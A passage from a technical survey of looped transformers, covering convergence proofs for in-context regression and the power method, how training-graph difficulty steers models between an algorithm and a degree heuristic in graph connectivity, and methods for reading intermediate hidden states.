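Apart from the number of examples, the convergence theorem has the same restrictions as in the first section: no softmax, a single trainable matrix, standard Gaussian inputs and the population loss. The single trainable matrix most affects what the result means. For $d = 5$, the block's two weight matrices have 72 entries, and gradient flow trains only the 25 entries of $A$. The others stay fixed, one at 1 and the rest at 0. With these values, the update of $w_t$ above holds for every $A$, so the model can only perform some form of preconditioned gradient descent, even before training. Training finds a good step size for an algorithm that the designers built in. The theorem doesn't show that training would lead to gradient descent rather than a competing algorithm.

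In the experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues, training worked with far fewer examples than the theory requires. For $d = 5$, the loss converged and $A$ ended close to the identity for every number of examples $m$ above 1. When $m < d$, the examples don't determine $w^*$, so the loss cannot fall below $d - m$, but the block still learned a sensible step. For $d = 10$, one attention layer looped $T$ times reached roughly the same loss as an untied model with $T$ layers. Training converged more slowly with more loops, as the theory predicts.

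The exception was a single loop, for which $A$ did not converge to the identity. The optimal single step is $\frac{m}{m+d+1}$ times the identity, or 0.65 times the identity for $m = 20$ and $d = 10$, which probably explains the exception. A smaller step is better here because it reduces the error on prompts with an unusually large $S$.

Gatmiry and colleagues found that models trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more loops, and they list the reason as an open question. The update rule explains this too. If $A = aI$, each extra loop multiplies the error along an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $s$ by $1 - as$, so the error shrinks as long as $0 < as < 2$, however many loops the model was trained with. If a prompt has $as > 2$, the error diverges, as it did in the small example at $A = 1$. On Gaussian data such prompts are rare when $m$ is much larger than $d$, but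 their probability is never zero, so the loss averaged over all possible prompts must eventually rise as loops are added.

The paper's theorem on transfer shows that, for a fixed $T$, the squared error shrinks roughly like $(1-\zeta)^{2T}$ when $m$ is very large and the new prompt's covariance lies between $\zeta\Sigma^*$ and $(2-\zeta)\Sigma^*$. With $\zeta = 0.5$ and five loops, the squared error falls by a factor of about 1,000.

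### Showing that the loop beats a single step

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, pointed out that the guarantee of Gatmiry and colleagues for multiple loops is no better than one for a single loop. The earlier upper bound on the final loss grows like $4^T$ and shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{m}$. One gradient step achieves a loss of order $d^2/m$, which is lower for every combination of $m$, $d$ and $T$. This criticism applies to the proof, not the trained model, because the actual loss can be far below an upper bound.

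For $d = 1$, $T = 2$ and $a = 1$, the loss after two loops is exactly the fourth central moment of the sample variance, $12/m^2 + 48/m^3$. The best single step has a loss of $2/(m+2)$.

| | $m = 100$ | $m = 65{,}536$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always output zero | 1 | 1 |
| Best single step | 0.020 | 0.00003 |
| Two loops with $a = 1$ | 0.0012 | 0.000000003 |
| Bound from the minimizer theorem | does not apply | 1 |

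The theorem first applies at 65,536 examples, and there it guarantees only that the optimal loop is no worse than always outputting zero.

Huang and colleagues keep the same model and training objective but estimate the gradient differently. Instead of computing the moments of $S$ one by one, they use the fact that $S$ is close to the identity with very high probability, with a typical deviation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. The first-order effect of that deviation averages to zero. The rare prompts with a large deviation contribute little, because their probability falls exponentially. The gradient is then

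$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(A) \approx -2T\,(I - A)^{2T-1},$$

and this approximation holds until the eigenvalues of $A$ are within about $\sqrt{T^2 d \log^2 d/m}$ of 1. Before that point, the eigenvalue furthest from 1 moves steadily towards it, so gradient flow provably closes the gap down to the level of the noise in $S$.

The resulting theorem needs only $m$ of order $T^2 d \log^2 d$, so the exponential dependence on the loop count disappears. Gradient flow reaches any loss $\xi$ above a floor of order

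$$d\left(\frac{T^2 d\log^2 d}{m}\right)^T$$

in a time of order $\frac{1}{T^2}(d/\xi)^{(T-1)/T}$. (The theorem as stated omits the leading factor $d$, which appears in its proof.) For $T \geq 2$ and large enough $m$, the floor is below the best possible loss of a single step. With a number of loops proportional to $\log d$, the loss can be smaller than any chosen power of $1/d$.

This result proves that training a loop can help. It keeps the other simplifications, and its constants are unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how many examples are needed for a particular $d$.

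That paper mainly studies a related model that writes its estimates of $w^*$ as successive tokens. Training uses intermediate supervision, scoring every estimate against the result of a gradient step. The training time grows only with $\log d + \log(1/\varepsilon)$ for a target loss $\varepsilon$, whereas the loop's training time with final-answer supervision grows as a power of $1/\xi$. The loss decays exponentially, much as in the $T = 1$ column of the earlier table, because each score depends on a single step.

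### An efficient loop without a training theorem

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency*, also remove the need for an exponential number of examples, proving that a linear looped transformer needs only a number proportional to $d$. The weights stay at values they chose by hand, so "efficiently learn in-context" in the title refers to what the loop does with the examples in the prompt, not to training.

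Their task is a variant of regression. The prompt gives examples $y_i = x_i \cdot \theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ is a hidden vector of length 1, together with a number $\alpha$. The model must output a vector $v$ with $v \cdot \theta^*$ close to $\alpha$. With the chosen weights, the last row of the hidden state equals $-\alpha\theta^{(t)}$ after $t$ loops, where $\theta^{(t)}$ is the $t$-th iterate of gradient descent. A standard result from convex optimization then bounds the error after $T$ loops by

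$$|\alpha|\, e^{-T/(2\kappa)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$, and $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the inputs $x_i$.

For $d = 4$, the average $\kappa$ in their simulations was 4.57 with 16 examples and 1.62 with 128. The bound therefore reaches 1% of $|\alpha|$ after about 42 loops with 16 examples and about 15 with 128. The simulations ran gradient descent directly for 200 steps, without a trained transformer, so they test the optimization bound.

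The theorem's step size is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$, so it differs between prompts. Trained weights are the same for every prompt, so a trained model would have to compute the step size from the examples to match the construction. Chen and colleagues describe their setting as more practical than that of Gatmiry and colleagues because the model needs no prior knowledge of the input distribution. But the step size gives the model information about each prompt that the trained matrix $A$ never receives.

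Their result is thus the kind of existence claim that Gatmiry and colleagues started from. It shows that running many steps of gradient descent doesn't inherently require an exponential number of examples, but the theorem by Huang and colleagues is the one that removes this requirement from a proof about training.

### The power method

All these regression models lack layer normalization, which real transformers use in every block. Wu and colleagues prove convergence for a model that has it, in the paper whose slowly growing coefficients were discussed earlier. The task is to find a leading principal component, the direction in which a set of vectors has the most weight. Given $m$ unit vectors as the columns of a matrix $X$, this is the eigenvector of $XX^\top$ with the largest eigenvalue.

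The power method is a classical algorithm for finding the leading eigenvector of $XX^\top$. It starts from a random vector $a$, multiplies it repeatedly by $XX^\top$, and rescales it to length 1 after each multiplication. The component along the leading eigenvector grows fastest, so the others fade. If the two largest eigenvalues are $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$, the error is multiplied by about $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ at each step.

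The model receives the columns of $X$ and a random unit vector $a$. Its block has linear attention, a residual connection and a normalization that divides each column by its length. The loss is the squared distance from the output vector after $T$ loops to the space of leading components. The power method does not appear in the loss, and all entries of both weight matrices are trainable. But training starts with one matrix equal to zero and the other zero except for an identity submatrix.

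Wu and colleagues prove that, under gradient descent on the population loss with a small enough step size, only one block of each matrix is ever non-zero, and each of these blocks stays a multiple of the identity. If $\rho$ is the product of the two multipliers, each loop computes

$$a \leftarrow \frac{(I + \rho\, XX^\top)\,a}{\|(I + \rho\, XX^\top)\,a\|}.$$

The identity comes from the residual connection, which adds the old vector back. Training increases $\rho$ without limit, like the square root of the number of training steps, so the old vector's share shrinks to zero and the loop converges to $T$ steps of the power method. The loss converges to the loss of those $T$ steps, which is positive because a finite number of power steps doesn't reach the exact answer.

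For example, six unit vectors in three dimensions can produce eigenvalues of 3, 2 and 1. Each loop then multiplies the error by $(1+2\rho)/(1+3\rho)$, which is 0.75 for $\rho = 1$ and 0.677 for $\rho = 10$, compared with 0.667 for the exact power method. A moderate $\rho$ is therefore nearly as good as the limit $\rho \to \infty$. In the limit of long training, the power method's convergence rate holds for any test matrix with unit columns, provided that $a$ has some component along the leading direction.

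Wu and colleagues trained a single layer to reproduce one step of the power method, with and without normalization. The loss falls to zero with normalization, but without it $\rho$ settles at a finite value and the loss stays positive. In the example with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1, and $XX^\top a$ as the target, $\rho$ converges to 0.57. If that layer is looped, each loop multiplies the error by 0.79, so ten loops leave about 9% of the initial error, compared with under 2% for the power method.

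However, the unnormalized layer fails only from this starting point, where the block of each weight matrix that acts on $a$ itself is zero. If these two blocks were multiples of the identity with a product of −1, they would cancel the old vector exactly, and the layer would output $XX^\top a$ with zero loss. But the blocks affect the output only through their product, so when both are zero, neither receives any gradient. Both stay at zero, and training never reaches this solution.

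The same two blocks also qualify the main theorem. Wu and colleagues describe their result as an "algorithmic implicit bias", meaning that gradient descent selects the power method among the many algorithms that could solve the task. If the product of the two blocks is −2.5 and $\rho = 1$, each loop multiplies $a$ by $XX^\top - 1.5I$ before the normalization. In the example, this changes the eigenvalues from 3, 2 and 1 to 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The error then shrinks by a factor of 3 per loop instead of 1.5, and after ten loops it is about 1,000 times smaller than with the power method. This algorithm has finite weights and a lower training loss, so the power method isn't the best algorithm the architecture can run on such data. Training finds the power method because the starting weights rule out the better algorithm.

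The experiments don't show whether training from generic initial weights would lead elsewhere, because they started from the special weights that the theorem assumes. They used 16-dimensional data, 32 vectors per input, ten loops and ordinary stochastic gradient descent on 10,000 samples. The weights developed the predicted structure and grew at about the predicted rate.

### What symmetry and restricted weights contribute

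The convergence proofs in this section rely heavily on rotational symmetry. If $\Sigma^* = I$, rotating all the inputs and $w^*$ together does not change the distribution of regression prompts. The loss is therefore the same for $A$ and for any rotated version $RAR^\top$. When $A$ starts as a multiple of the identity, no direction is special, so the gradient is also a multiple of the identity and $A$ remains one throughout training. The matrix problem is then a problem in a single number $a$, with the loss

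$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^d (1 - a s_i)^{2T},$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_d$ are the eigenvalues of $S$. This function is convex in $a$ for every $m$ and $T$, so gradient flow can't get stuck. Gradient dominance is necessary only for less symmetric starts, and even from a general symmetric $A$ the eigenvectors stay fixed and only the $d$ eigenvalues change.

Wu and colleagues obtain a similar reduction for the power method from Schur's lemma, an algebraic result about matrices that commute with a group of transformations. The two weight matrices in their experiments have 2,048 entries in total, but the theory has to track only two numbers.

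Symmetry helps here because the solution, the identity matrix, treats every direction alike, so training doesn't have to single one out. Symmetry hindered training in the task that Abbe and colleagues analysed, where the answer depended on combining particular input slots. The permutation walk is closer to that case, because its block has to link each destination token to the source token just before it, and weights that treat all positions alike can't do that.

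The fixed weights determine which algorithms are possible. In the regression proofs, they allow only gradient descent. In the power-method proof, every weight is nominally trainable, but the weight blocks that start at zero have nearly the same effect.

Some evidence suggests that the special starting weights aren't always essential. Huang and colleagues trained their token-writing model from random weights, with 10 dimensions and 20 examples per prompt. All the weights went to zero except those in the two blocks that their construction uses, and these matched the construction up to a scaling factor. But that model had intermediate supervision, so its training data already contained the steps of gradient descent.

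## How training data decide between algorithm and heuristic in graph connectivity

The proofs for regression and the power method leave few algorithms that training could arrive at, but in graph connectivity a transformer can either follow edges or guess from node degrees, and on random graphs the guess is often right. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses which training graphs favour each solution. The transformers it studies do not share weights across layers, but later work extends a similar analysis to a looped block.

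### The task and the matrix-power algorithm

Take a graph with $n$ nodes, and let $A$ be the $n \times n$ matrix with $A_{ij} = 1$ if $i = j$ or an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. The model receives $A$ and must decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path joins them.

Matrix powers solve this task. Entry $(i,j)$ of $A^m$ counts the walks of $m$ steps from $i$ to $j$, and the ones on the diagonal let a walk stay at a node for a step, so the entry is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most $m$ edges apart. In the chain 1–2–3–4, the entry for nodes 1 and 4 is 0 in $A^2$ and 1 in $A^3$. The power $m$ only has to be as large as the graph's diameter, which in this section means the largest distance between two connected nodes.

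Ye and colleagues first trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge is present with probability 0.08. They scored a graph as correct only if the model was right on every pair of nodes. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but scored close to zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other).

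Memorization can't explain the good score, since the models saw a billion graphs once each and there are about $10^{57}$ graphs on 20 labelled nodes. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding layers fixed the failure.

### An exact limit on distance

To find the cause, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified model called the disentangled transformer. It has no feed-forward part and replaces softmax with a ReLU. Each layer places its output beside the old hidden state instead of adding it:

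$$h_0 = [\,I,\; A\,], \qquad h_\ell = \Big[\,h_{\ell-1},\;\; \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_{\ell-1} W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^\top\big)\, h_{\ell-1}\Big].$$

The output is the sum of the $n \times n$ blocks in the last hidden state, and a positive entry means "connected". The hidden state doubles in width at every layer, so $W_2$ is larger than $W_1$ and the layers cannot share weights.

If every $W_\ell$ is the identity matrix, each layer triples the distance the model covers. Suppose row $i$ of the hidden state marks the nodes within $r$ edges of node $i$. Attention gives nodes $i$ and $k$ a positive score if their marked sets overlap, which happens when they are at most $2r$ edges apart. Node $i$ then copies the row of $k$, which reaches another $r$ edges, so the range of node $i$ becomes $3r$. In matrix terms, the layer turns $A^m$ into $A^{3m}$, and $L$ layers solve connectivity on every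 graph of diameter up to $3^L$. Four layers are enough for any graph of 64 nodes, whereas the doubling recursion of Merrill and Sabharwal needs six rounds.

No other non-negative weights do better. For any such weights, and for $n \geq \frac{7}{3} \cdot 3^L + 2$ nodes, there is a graph of diameter $3^L + 1$ on which the model makes a mistake. The proof has two cases. If no layer links nodes from separate components, the distance information travels can at most triple per layer, so the model misses the most distant pair. If some layer does link two unconnected nodes on some graph, one can build a new graph from the few edges that caused the mistake and a long chain elsewhere, and the mistake survives to the output. A model can therefore detect connections over distances greater than $3^L$ only if it also links some unconnected nodes.

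Trained models showed the same limit, although training didn't force their weights to be non-negative. Two-layer models on 24 nodes were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart and unreliable beyond that. For three-layer models on 64 nodes, the boundary was 27 edges. Connected nodes in two ten-node chains are at most 9 edges apart, so a two-layer model has the capacity to solve them, and the failure must come from training.

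### The algorithmic channel and the degree channel

Relabelling the nodes of a graph doesn't change which of them are connected. If every layer respects this symmetry and the weights are non-negative, then each $n \times n$ block of $W_\ell$ has the form

$$a\,I + b\,J,$$

where $I$ is the identity and $J$ is the matrix of ones. For one layer and eight nodes, this reduces 256 weights to eight numbers. Ye and colleagues trained models from random weights without imposing this form, and the weights ended up close to it.

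The $I$ term is the algorithmic channel, which computes the matrix powers. It compares two rows entry by entry, so a pair gets a positive score only if both rows mark the same node. The $J$ term compares only the row sums. A row of $A$ sums to the node's degree plus one, so this channel produces scores such as the product of two row sums, regardless of where the edges are.

The out-of-distribution tests are hard for a score that multiplies two nodes' row sums. In two cliques of ten nodes, every row sums to 10, so every pair scores 100, connected or not. In two chains of ten, the end nodes have row sums of 2 and the inner nodes 3. The two ends of one chain are connected and score 4, while two inner nodes from different chains are unconnected and score 9. No threshold on the score can accept the first pair and reject the second.

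### Which graphs strengthen which channel

The analysis uses a cross-entropy loss in which a score $z$ becomes the probability $\varphi = 1 - e^{-\alpha z}$ that the pair is connected, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Let $D_{ij} \geq 0$ be the rate at which the score of pair $(i,j)$ rises when the degree channel grows. The loss then changes at the rate

$$\alpha\;\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\sum_{\text{unconnected}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected}} \frac{1 - \varphi_{ij}}{\varphi_{ij}}\, D_{ij}\Bigg].$$

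The first sum penalizes false connections, and the second rewards higher scores for connected pairs. If the penalty is larger, gradient descent shrinks the degree channel. Each unconnected pair has weight 1, but the weight of a connected pair falls as $\varphi$, its predicted probability of being connected, rises. The weight is 99 at $\varphi = 0.01$ and 0.01 at $\varphi = 0.99$, so a single connected pair that the model misses can outweigh dozens of unconnected pairs.

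Training therefore has two phases. At first the model is unsure of every pair, the reward is large, and both channels grow. In a one-layer model on eight-node graphs, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. Once the model has learned the easy pairs, the mix of graphs decides what happens next:

- Disconnected graphs within capacity penalize the degree channel, because the algorithmic channel already handles their connected pairs.
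- Connected graphs with a diameter above $3^L$ strengthen the degree channel, because it is the only one that can raise the score of their distant pairs.

Graphs of either kind strengthen the algorithmic channel or leave it unchanged, since on its own it never links separate components.

A simplified example shows how the balance shifts with the share of hard graphs. Take a one-layer model, whose capacity is 3, and train it on eight-node graphs. A fraction $f$ of them are single chains of eight nodes, in which 10 pairs are more than three edges apart. The rest are two chains of four, with 16 unconnected pairs. Suppose the algorithmic channel handles all the close pairs perfectly and the degree channel gives every other pair the same probability $\varphi$. The loss is lowest at

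$$\varphi = \frac{10f}{10f + 16(1-f)}.$$

With 1% long chains, $\varphi$ is 0.006, and with 10% it is 0.065. If the model answers "connected" only above 0.5, these values do no harm. Once the share of long chains exceeds about 62%, $\varphi$ exceeds 0.5 and the model answers "connected" for every pair. A real degree channel can distinguish some graphs by their degrees, so it may become useful at a smaller share.

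The convergence theorem covers gradient descent on the population loss with weight decay and a projection that keeps the weights non-negative. Every limit point is stationary, and if the penalty exceeds the reward at that point, the degree channel is exactly zero. This condition depends on the trained model's scores and the data, so one can't check it in advance from the training distribution. The theorem doesn't establish that any particular random-graph distribution satisfies it.

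### Choosing training graphs by difficulty

This analysis implies that training only on graphs within the model's capacity should favor the algorithm over the heuristic. When Ye and colleagues trained the one-layer model only on graphs of diameter up to 3, nearly 100% of the squared size of its weights ended up in the algorithmic channel. The ordinary two-layer transformers also improved when trained on 20-node graphs of diameter up to 9, generalizing to the two chains and doing better on the two cliques.

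Training on even easier graphs did not help. One-layer models trained on graphs of diameter up to 2 solved two-chain tests of size 2 but failed at size 3. Those trained on diameters up to 4 struggled at both sizes, and a limit of 3 gave the best balance. The theory treats all disconnected graphs within the model's capacity alike, so it explains the poor results with a limit of 4 but not the failure with a limit of 2. The experiments indicate that a model also needs training graphs at the edge of its capacity.

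This may be why extra layers didn't help the original models. A three-layer model can handle distances up to 27, more than any 20-node graph contains, so every training graph is within capacity. By the theory alone, training should then favour the algorithm, yet the deeper models still failed on chains and cliques. Their training set was too easy in the same sense, because it had no graphs with distances near 27.

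When Ye and colleagues mixed a small share of graphs that were too hard into the training data, the models still solved the two-chain tests perfectly, as long as the algorithmic channel held more than roughly 90% of the squared size of the weights. The degree channel was still present, but too weak to change the answers.

### A looped block with one effective parameter

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* keeps the hidden state at $n \times n$, so a single block can run any number of times. The input is the matrix $P$ for one step of a slow random walk. In a chain, a walker at an inner node stays with probability 1/2 and moves to each neighbour with probability 1/4. (In general, $P = I - \mathcal{D}/(2 d_{\max})$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the graph's Laplacian, the diagonal matrix of degrees minus the matrix of edges, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest degree.) Repeated steps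 spread the walker evenly over its component, so $P^m$ approaches the training target, a matrix $\Pi$ whose entries are $1/s$ for pairs in the same component of size $s$ and 0 for all others.

The block is attention without softmax,

$$H_{t+1} = \mathrm{normalize}\big((H_t W H_t^\top)\, H_t V\big), \qquad H_0 = P,$$

where the normalization divides each row by its sum. With $W = V = I$, each loop cubes the matrix, so $t$ loops compute $P^{3^t}$.

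Let $E$ be the matrix with every entry equal to $1/n$. Training starts from

$$W = w_1(I - E) + w_2 E, \qquad V = v_1(I - E) + v_2 E,$$

with four positive numbers. These are the same two channels as before, because $E$ is a multiple of $J$. If relabelling the nodes doesn't change the training distribution, gradient flow on the population loss preserves this form. The output then depends on the weights only through $g = w_1 v_1 / (w_2 v_2)$:

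$$H_t = E + g^{(3^t-1)/2}\,\big(P^{3^t} - E\big).$$

At $g = 1$ the block computes pure matrix powers. If $g$ is below 1, each loop also moves the state towards the uniform matrix $E$, which makes every pair look slightly connected. The rows of $P$ all sum to 1, so this version of the global channel carries no information about degrees.

Two properties of the training graphs determine $g$. The first, $k$, is the average number of components minus one. The second, $d$, is the error that remains after $3^{T_{\text{train}}}$ steps of the walk, measured as the average sum of squared entries of $P^{3^{T_{\text{train}}}} - \Pi$. Write $q = g^{(3^{T_{\text{train}}}-1)/2}$ for the factor on the graph signal after the last training loop. The final error splits into two orthogonal parts:

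$$H_{T_{\text{train}}} - \Pi = q\,\big(P^{3^{T_{\text{train}}}} - \Pi\big) - (1 - q)(\Pi - E).$$

The squared size of $\Pi - E$ is the number of components minus one, so the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[k(1-q)^2 + d\,q^2\big].$$

This is a parabola in $q$ with its minimum at $q = k/(k+d)$, and solving for $g$ gives

$$g = \Big(1 + \frac{d}{k}\Big)^{-2/(3^{T_{\text{train}}}-1)}.$$

Gradient flow provably converges to this value at an exponential rate. If $d$ is positive, training therefore shrinks the graph signal slightly instead of reaching the exact algorithm, because the signal still contains an unresolved error. For $d/k = 0.1$, the optimal loss is only 9% below the loss at $g = 1$. But the trained block eventually joins separate components, which a block with $g = 1$ would never do, however long it ran.

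### A finite window of useful test loops

At test time the factor on the graph signal is

$$\Big(1 + \frac{d}{k}\Big)^{-(3^{T_{\text{test}}}-1)/(3^{T_{\text{train}}}-1)}.$$

Suppose $d/k = 0.1$ and $T_{\text{train}} = 2$, so $3^{T_{\text{train}}} - 1 = 8$. Training on 14 separate four-node chains gives a similar $d/k$, about 0.06. With four test loops, the exponent is $-80/8 = -10$ and the factor is $1.1^{-10} \approx 0.39$. With five, the factor is $1.1^{-30.25} \approx 0.06$.

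The model classifies a pair as connected if $H_{ij}/\sqrt{H_{ii}H_{jj}}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which is 0.5 in the experiments. The table shows this rule applied to a test graph of eight separate chains with seven nodes each.

| Test loops | Steps of the walk | Factor on the graph signal | Score, two ends of one chain | Highest score between chains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Misses connections |
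| 3 | 27 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.04 | Misses connections |
| 4 | 81 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.17 | All pairs correct |
| 5 | 243 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.68 | Joins all the chains |

The block solves this graph only when it runs exactly four loops. Although the two ends of a chain are only six edges apart, 27 steps are too few, because the score has to get close to its even value, not just become positive.

Each end of the window has its own formula. For the lower end, let $s$ be the size of the largest component and $\rho$ the largest eigenvalue of $P$ below 1, which measures how slowly the walk spreads. All connected pairs pass the threshold if

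$$T_{\text{test}} > \log_3 \frac{\ln\big[s(1+\tau)/(1-\tau)\big]}{-\ln \rho}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the test graph and the threshold, and the paper uses it as a measure of the graph's hardness.

For the upper end, let $x$ be the factor on the graph signal. An unconnected pair has the entry $(1-x)/n$, and each diagonal entry is at least $x/s + (1-x)/n$. With $y = (1-x)/x$, the score is therefore at most $y/(n/s + y)$, which stays below $\tau$ if $y < \tau n/((1-\tau)s)$. Substituting the formula for the factor gives

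$$T_{\text{test}} < \log_3\left[1 + \frac{3^{T_{\text{train}}}-1}{\ln(1+d/k)}\,\ln\Big(1 + \frac{\tau n}{(1-\tau)s}\Big)\right].$$

In the example, the two limits are 3.73 and 4.75. Both are sufficient conditions, so a block may also succeed outside them. On random graphs of 128 nodes, the researchers found that blocks succeeded over a wider range than the formulas guarantee. Accuracy rose and then fell as they added test loops.

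### Training difficulty relative to the loop count

More training loops widen the window by increasing $3^{T_{\text{train}}} - 1$ and by reducing $d$, because the walk has more steps in which to spread. If the slowest-spreading pattern accounts for most of the remaining error, a third training loop roughly cubes $d/k$, from 0.1 to 0.001. The upper limit in the example then rises from 4.75 to 9.97, so every loop count from four to nine is certain to work.

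The difficulty of the training graphs has the opposite effect. In one experiment, the researchers trained blocks on chains of a fixed length within 8,192 nodes, then tested them on longer and longer chains, up to 4,096 nodes, using the single test loop count that gave the best result. The table gives the longest chain up to which a block solved every length.

| Length of training chains | 5 training loops | 6 training loops | 7 training loops |
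|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1,000 | 4,096 (limit of the test) | not run |
| 21 | 96 | 1,549 | 4,096 (limit of the test) |
| 34 | 56 | 245 | 4,096 (limit of the test) |
| 56 | 31 | 98 | 618 |
| 93 | 32 | not run | 173 |

With five loops, blocks trained on chains of 13 nodes solved chains of 1,000, while blocks trained on chains of 93 solved nothing longer than 32. Training on longer chains made the model worse, even on the lengths it trained on. As in the untied models, the effect of the training graphs depends on how hard they are relative to what the model can compute in its training depth.

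The looped theory also allows a small share of hard training graphs, but they limit how many extra loops the block can safely run at test time. If a training graph is harder than some level $h$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then under further conditions on the number of nodes, the guaranteed number of extra loops grows in proportion to the smaller of $3^{T_{\text{train}}-h}$ and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

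### Why more training loops can slow learning

The loss depends on $g$ only through the power $q = g^e$, where $e = (3^{T_{\text{train}}}-1)/2$. With six training loops, $e$ is 364. If $g$ starts at 0.96, $q$ starts at about $3.5 \times 10^{-7}$, so the output is almost exactly the uniform matrix and a small change in $g$ leaves it that way. The proven convergence rate contains the factor $e^2 g^{2e}$, evaluated at the starting value when $g$ starts below its optimum:

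| Training loops | Factor for a start at $g = 0.96$ | Factor for a start at $g = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61 | 1,500 |
| 6 | 0.00000002 | 64,000 |
| 8 | about $10^{-109}$ | 15,000 |

The experimental results match this pattern. On mixtures of four- and eight-node chains, gradient descent from 0.96 converged with up to four loops. With six or eight loops and the same amount of computation, the loss stayed near its initial value at every stable learning rate the researchers tried.

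They then trained all 32,768 weights with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. On the smaller budget, four loops gave the best results. With ten times more computation, the blocks with four and six loops solved every type of test graph, but the block with eight hadn't improved on its starting weights. Starting at 0.999 let four, six and eight loops all succeed on the smaller budget. But that start is already close to the exact algorithm, and the untrained block solved harder graphs than one that started at 0.96, so training accounts for only part of this success.

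### What the proofs assume and what transfers

The looped theorem depends heavily on its starting point. Within the symmetric family of weights, the block can only mix powers of $P$ with the uniform matrix, so training sets the proportions of a given algorithm, much as it set a step size in the regression proofs. The input map also helps by building the random walk from the graph's degrees before the first loop, which removes the degree signal that competes with the algorithm in the untied models. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a block with no softmax, residual connection or feed-forward part. Because the weight matrices have one row per node, the "harder" test graphs have the same number of nodes but larger or more slowly mixing components.

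The evidence for ordinary transformers comes from the untied experiments, which used two-layer models with residual connections, layer normalization and feed-forward parts. These models showed the same limit at a distance of 9 and responded to the same selection of training graphs. But they still used ReLU attention instead of softmax, and they received each node's row of $A$ as a token, so they didn't have to assemble the graph from a list of edges.

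Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) also found in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that small transformers can learn to search graphs if the training distribution is right, and that learning becomes harder as the graphs grow. It remains open whether training looped transformers with softmax attention on connectivity leads to a similar finite window.

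## Reading the intermediate states of trained loops

In the connectivity proofs, one or a few numbers determine what the trained block does. A looped transformer with softmax attention and a million weights has no such summary, so researchers infer its algorithm from the hidden states between loops. The clearest findings come from small tasks where they know the correct intermediate results.

### Three ways to examine a state

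The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's final readout to $h_t$ after iteration $t$ and records the answer. On the eight-node walk in the first section, the block with a count would produce 5, 0, 3, 6 and 1. The logit lens adds no trained parts, but it finds an intermediate result only if the model stores it in the same format as a final answer, which final-answer supervision doesn't reward.

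A linear probe can read other formats. The experimenter collects the vector at one position from many runs, labels each vector with a known quantity, such as the node after three steps, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label. Sesodia and colleagues trained their probes on 4,000 prompts and tested them on 1,000 others with different permutations. They again measured selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy minus that of a control probe with shuffled labels. The control shows how accurate a probe can be when state and label have no real link. They called a node decodable if its selectivity reached 0.5.

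A successful probe shows that the state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, a donor and a receiver, copies part of the donor's hidden state into the receiver's run after some loop, and lets the remaining loops finish. If the receiver's answer changes as expected from the copied part, later loops use that part. Zhou and colleagues' swap of Mealy machine states, described earlier, was such a test.

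### Convergence time

These methods examine one state at a time. Zhang and colleagues instead measure how long the output takes to settle as inputs grow. Let $\hat y_i^t$ be the answer that the logit lens gives at position $i$ after loop $t$. For an input of length $n$ that the model solves, the convergence time is

$$\tau(n,i) = \min\{k : \hat y_i^t = \hat y_i^T \text{ for all } t \geq k\},$$

the first loop after which the answer at position $i$ never changes again. The largest $\tau(n,i)$ over all positions is the time the whole output takes.

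The serial algorithms, parallel algorithms and shortcuts classified earlier differ in how this time grows with length. If the task is to output a running product at every position, a serial algorithm that finishes $v$ positions per loop has $\tau(n,i) = \lceil i/v \rceil$. A parallel scan, which multiplies neighbours in pairs and then pairs of pairs, takes about $\log_2 n$ loops. The table gives the number of loops until the whole output settles for these algorithms and for a shortcut that always takes two loops.

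| Length $n$ | Serial, $v = 1$ | Serial, $v = 2$ | Parallel scan | Fixed-depth shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| 64 | 64 | 32 | 6 | 2 |

The faster serial algorithm and the scan differ by one loop at length 8 but by 26 at length 64, so the test needs inputs of several lengths. Zhang and colleagues require solved inputs at three or more lengths.

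To check the measure, they trained models on parity with one more input bit revealed in each loop, which forces a serial computation. In these models, $\tau$ grew by 1.00 loop per bit. The check on a shortcut case, parity trained with a fixed number of loops, was less clean. The theory predicts a flat line for a shortcut, but these models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.41 within the narrow range of lengths they solved. The slope must flatten eventually because $\tau$ can't exceed the loop count.

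Convergence time also depends on when an answer becomes readable, which may be after the model computes it. A block could in principle solve every position in its first two loops and then make one answer readable per loop. Its $\tau$ would grow linearly even though it didn't compute the answers serially. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their claims about mechanism to models they also tested by patching.

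### Why late loops reveal nothing about the algorithm

Before this work, two natural tests were to skip a loop and see whether the answer changed, and to check whether successive loops look alike internally. Both provably fail once the state has stopped changing.

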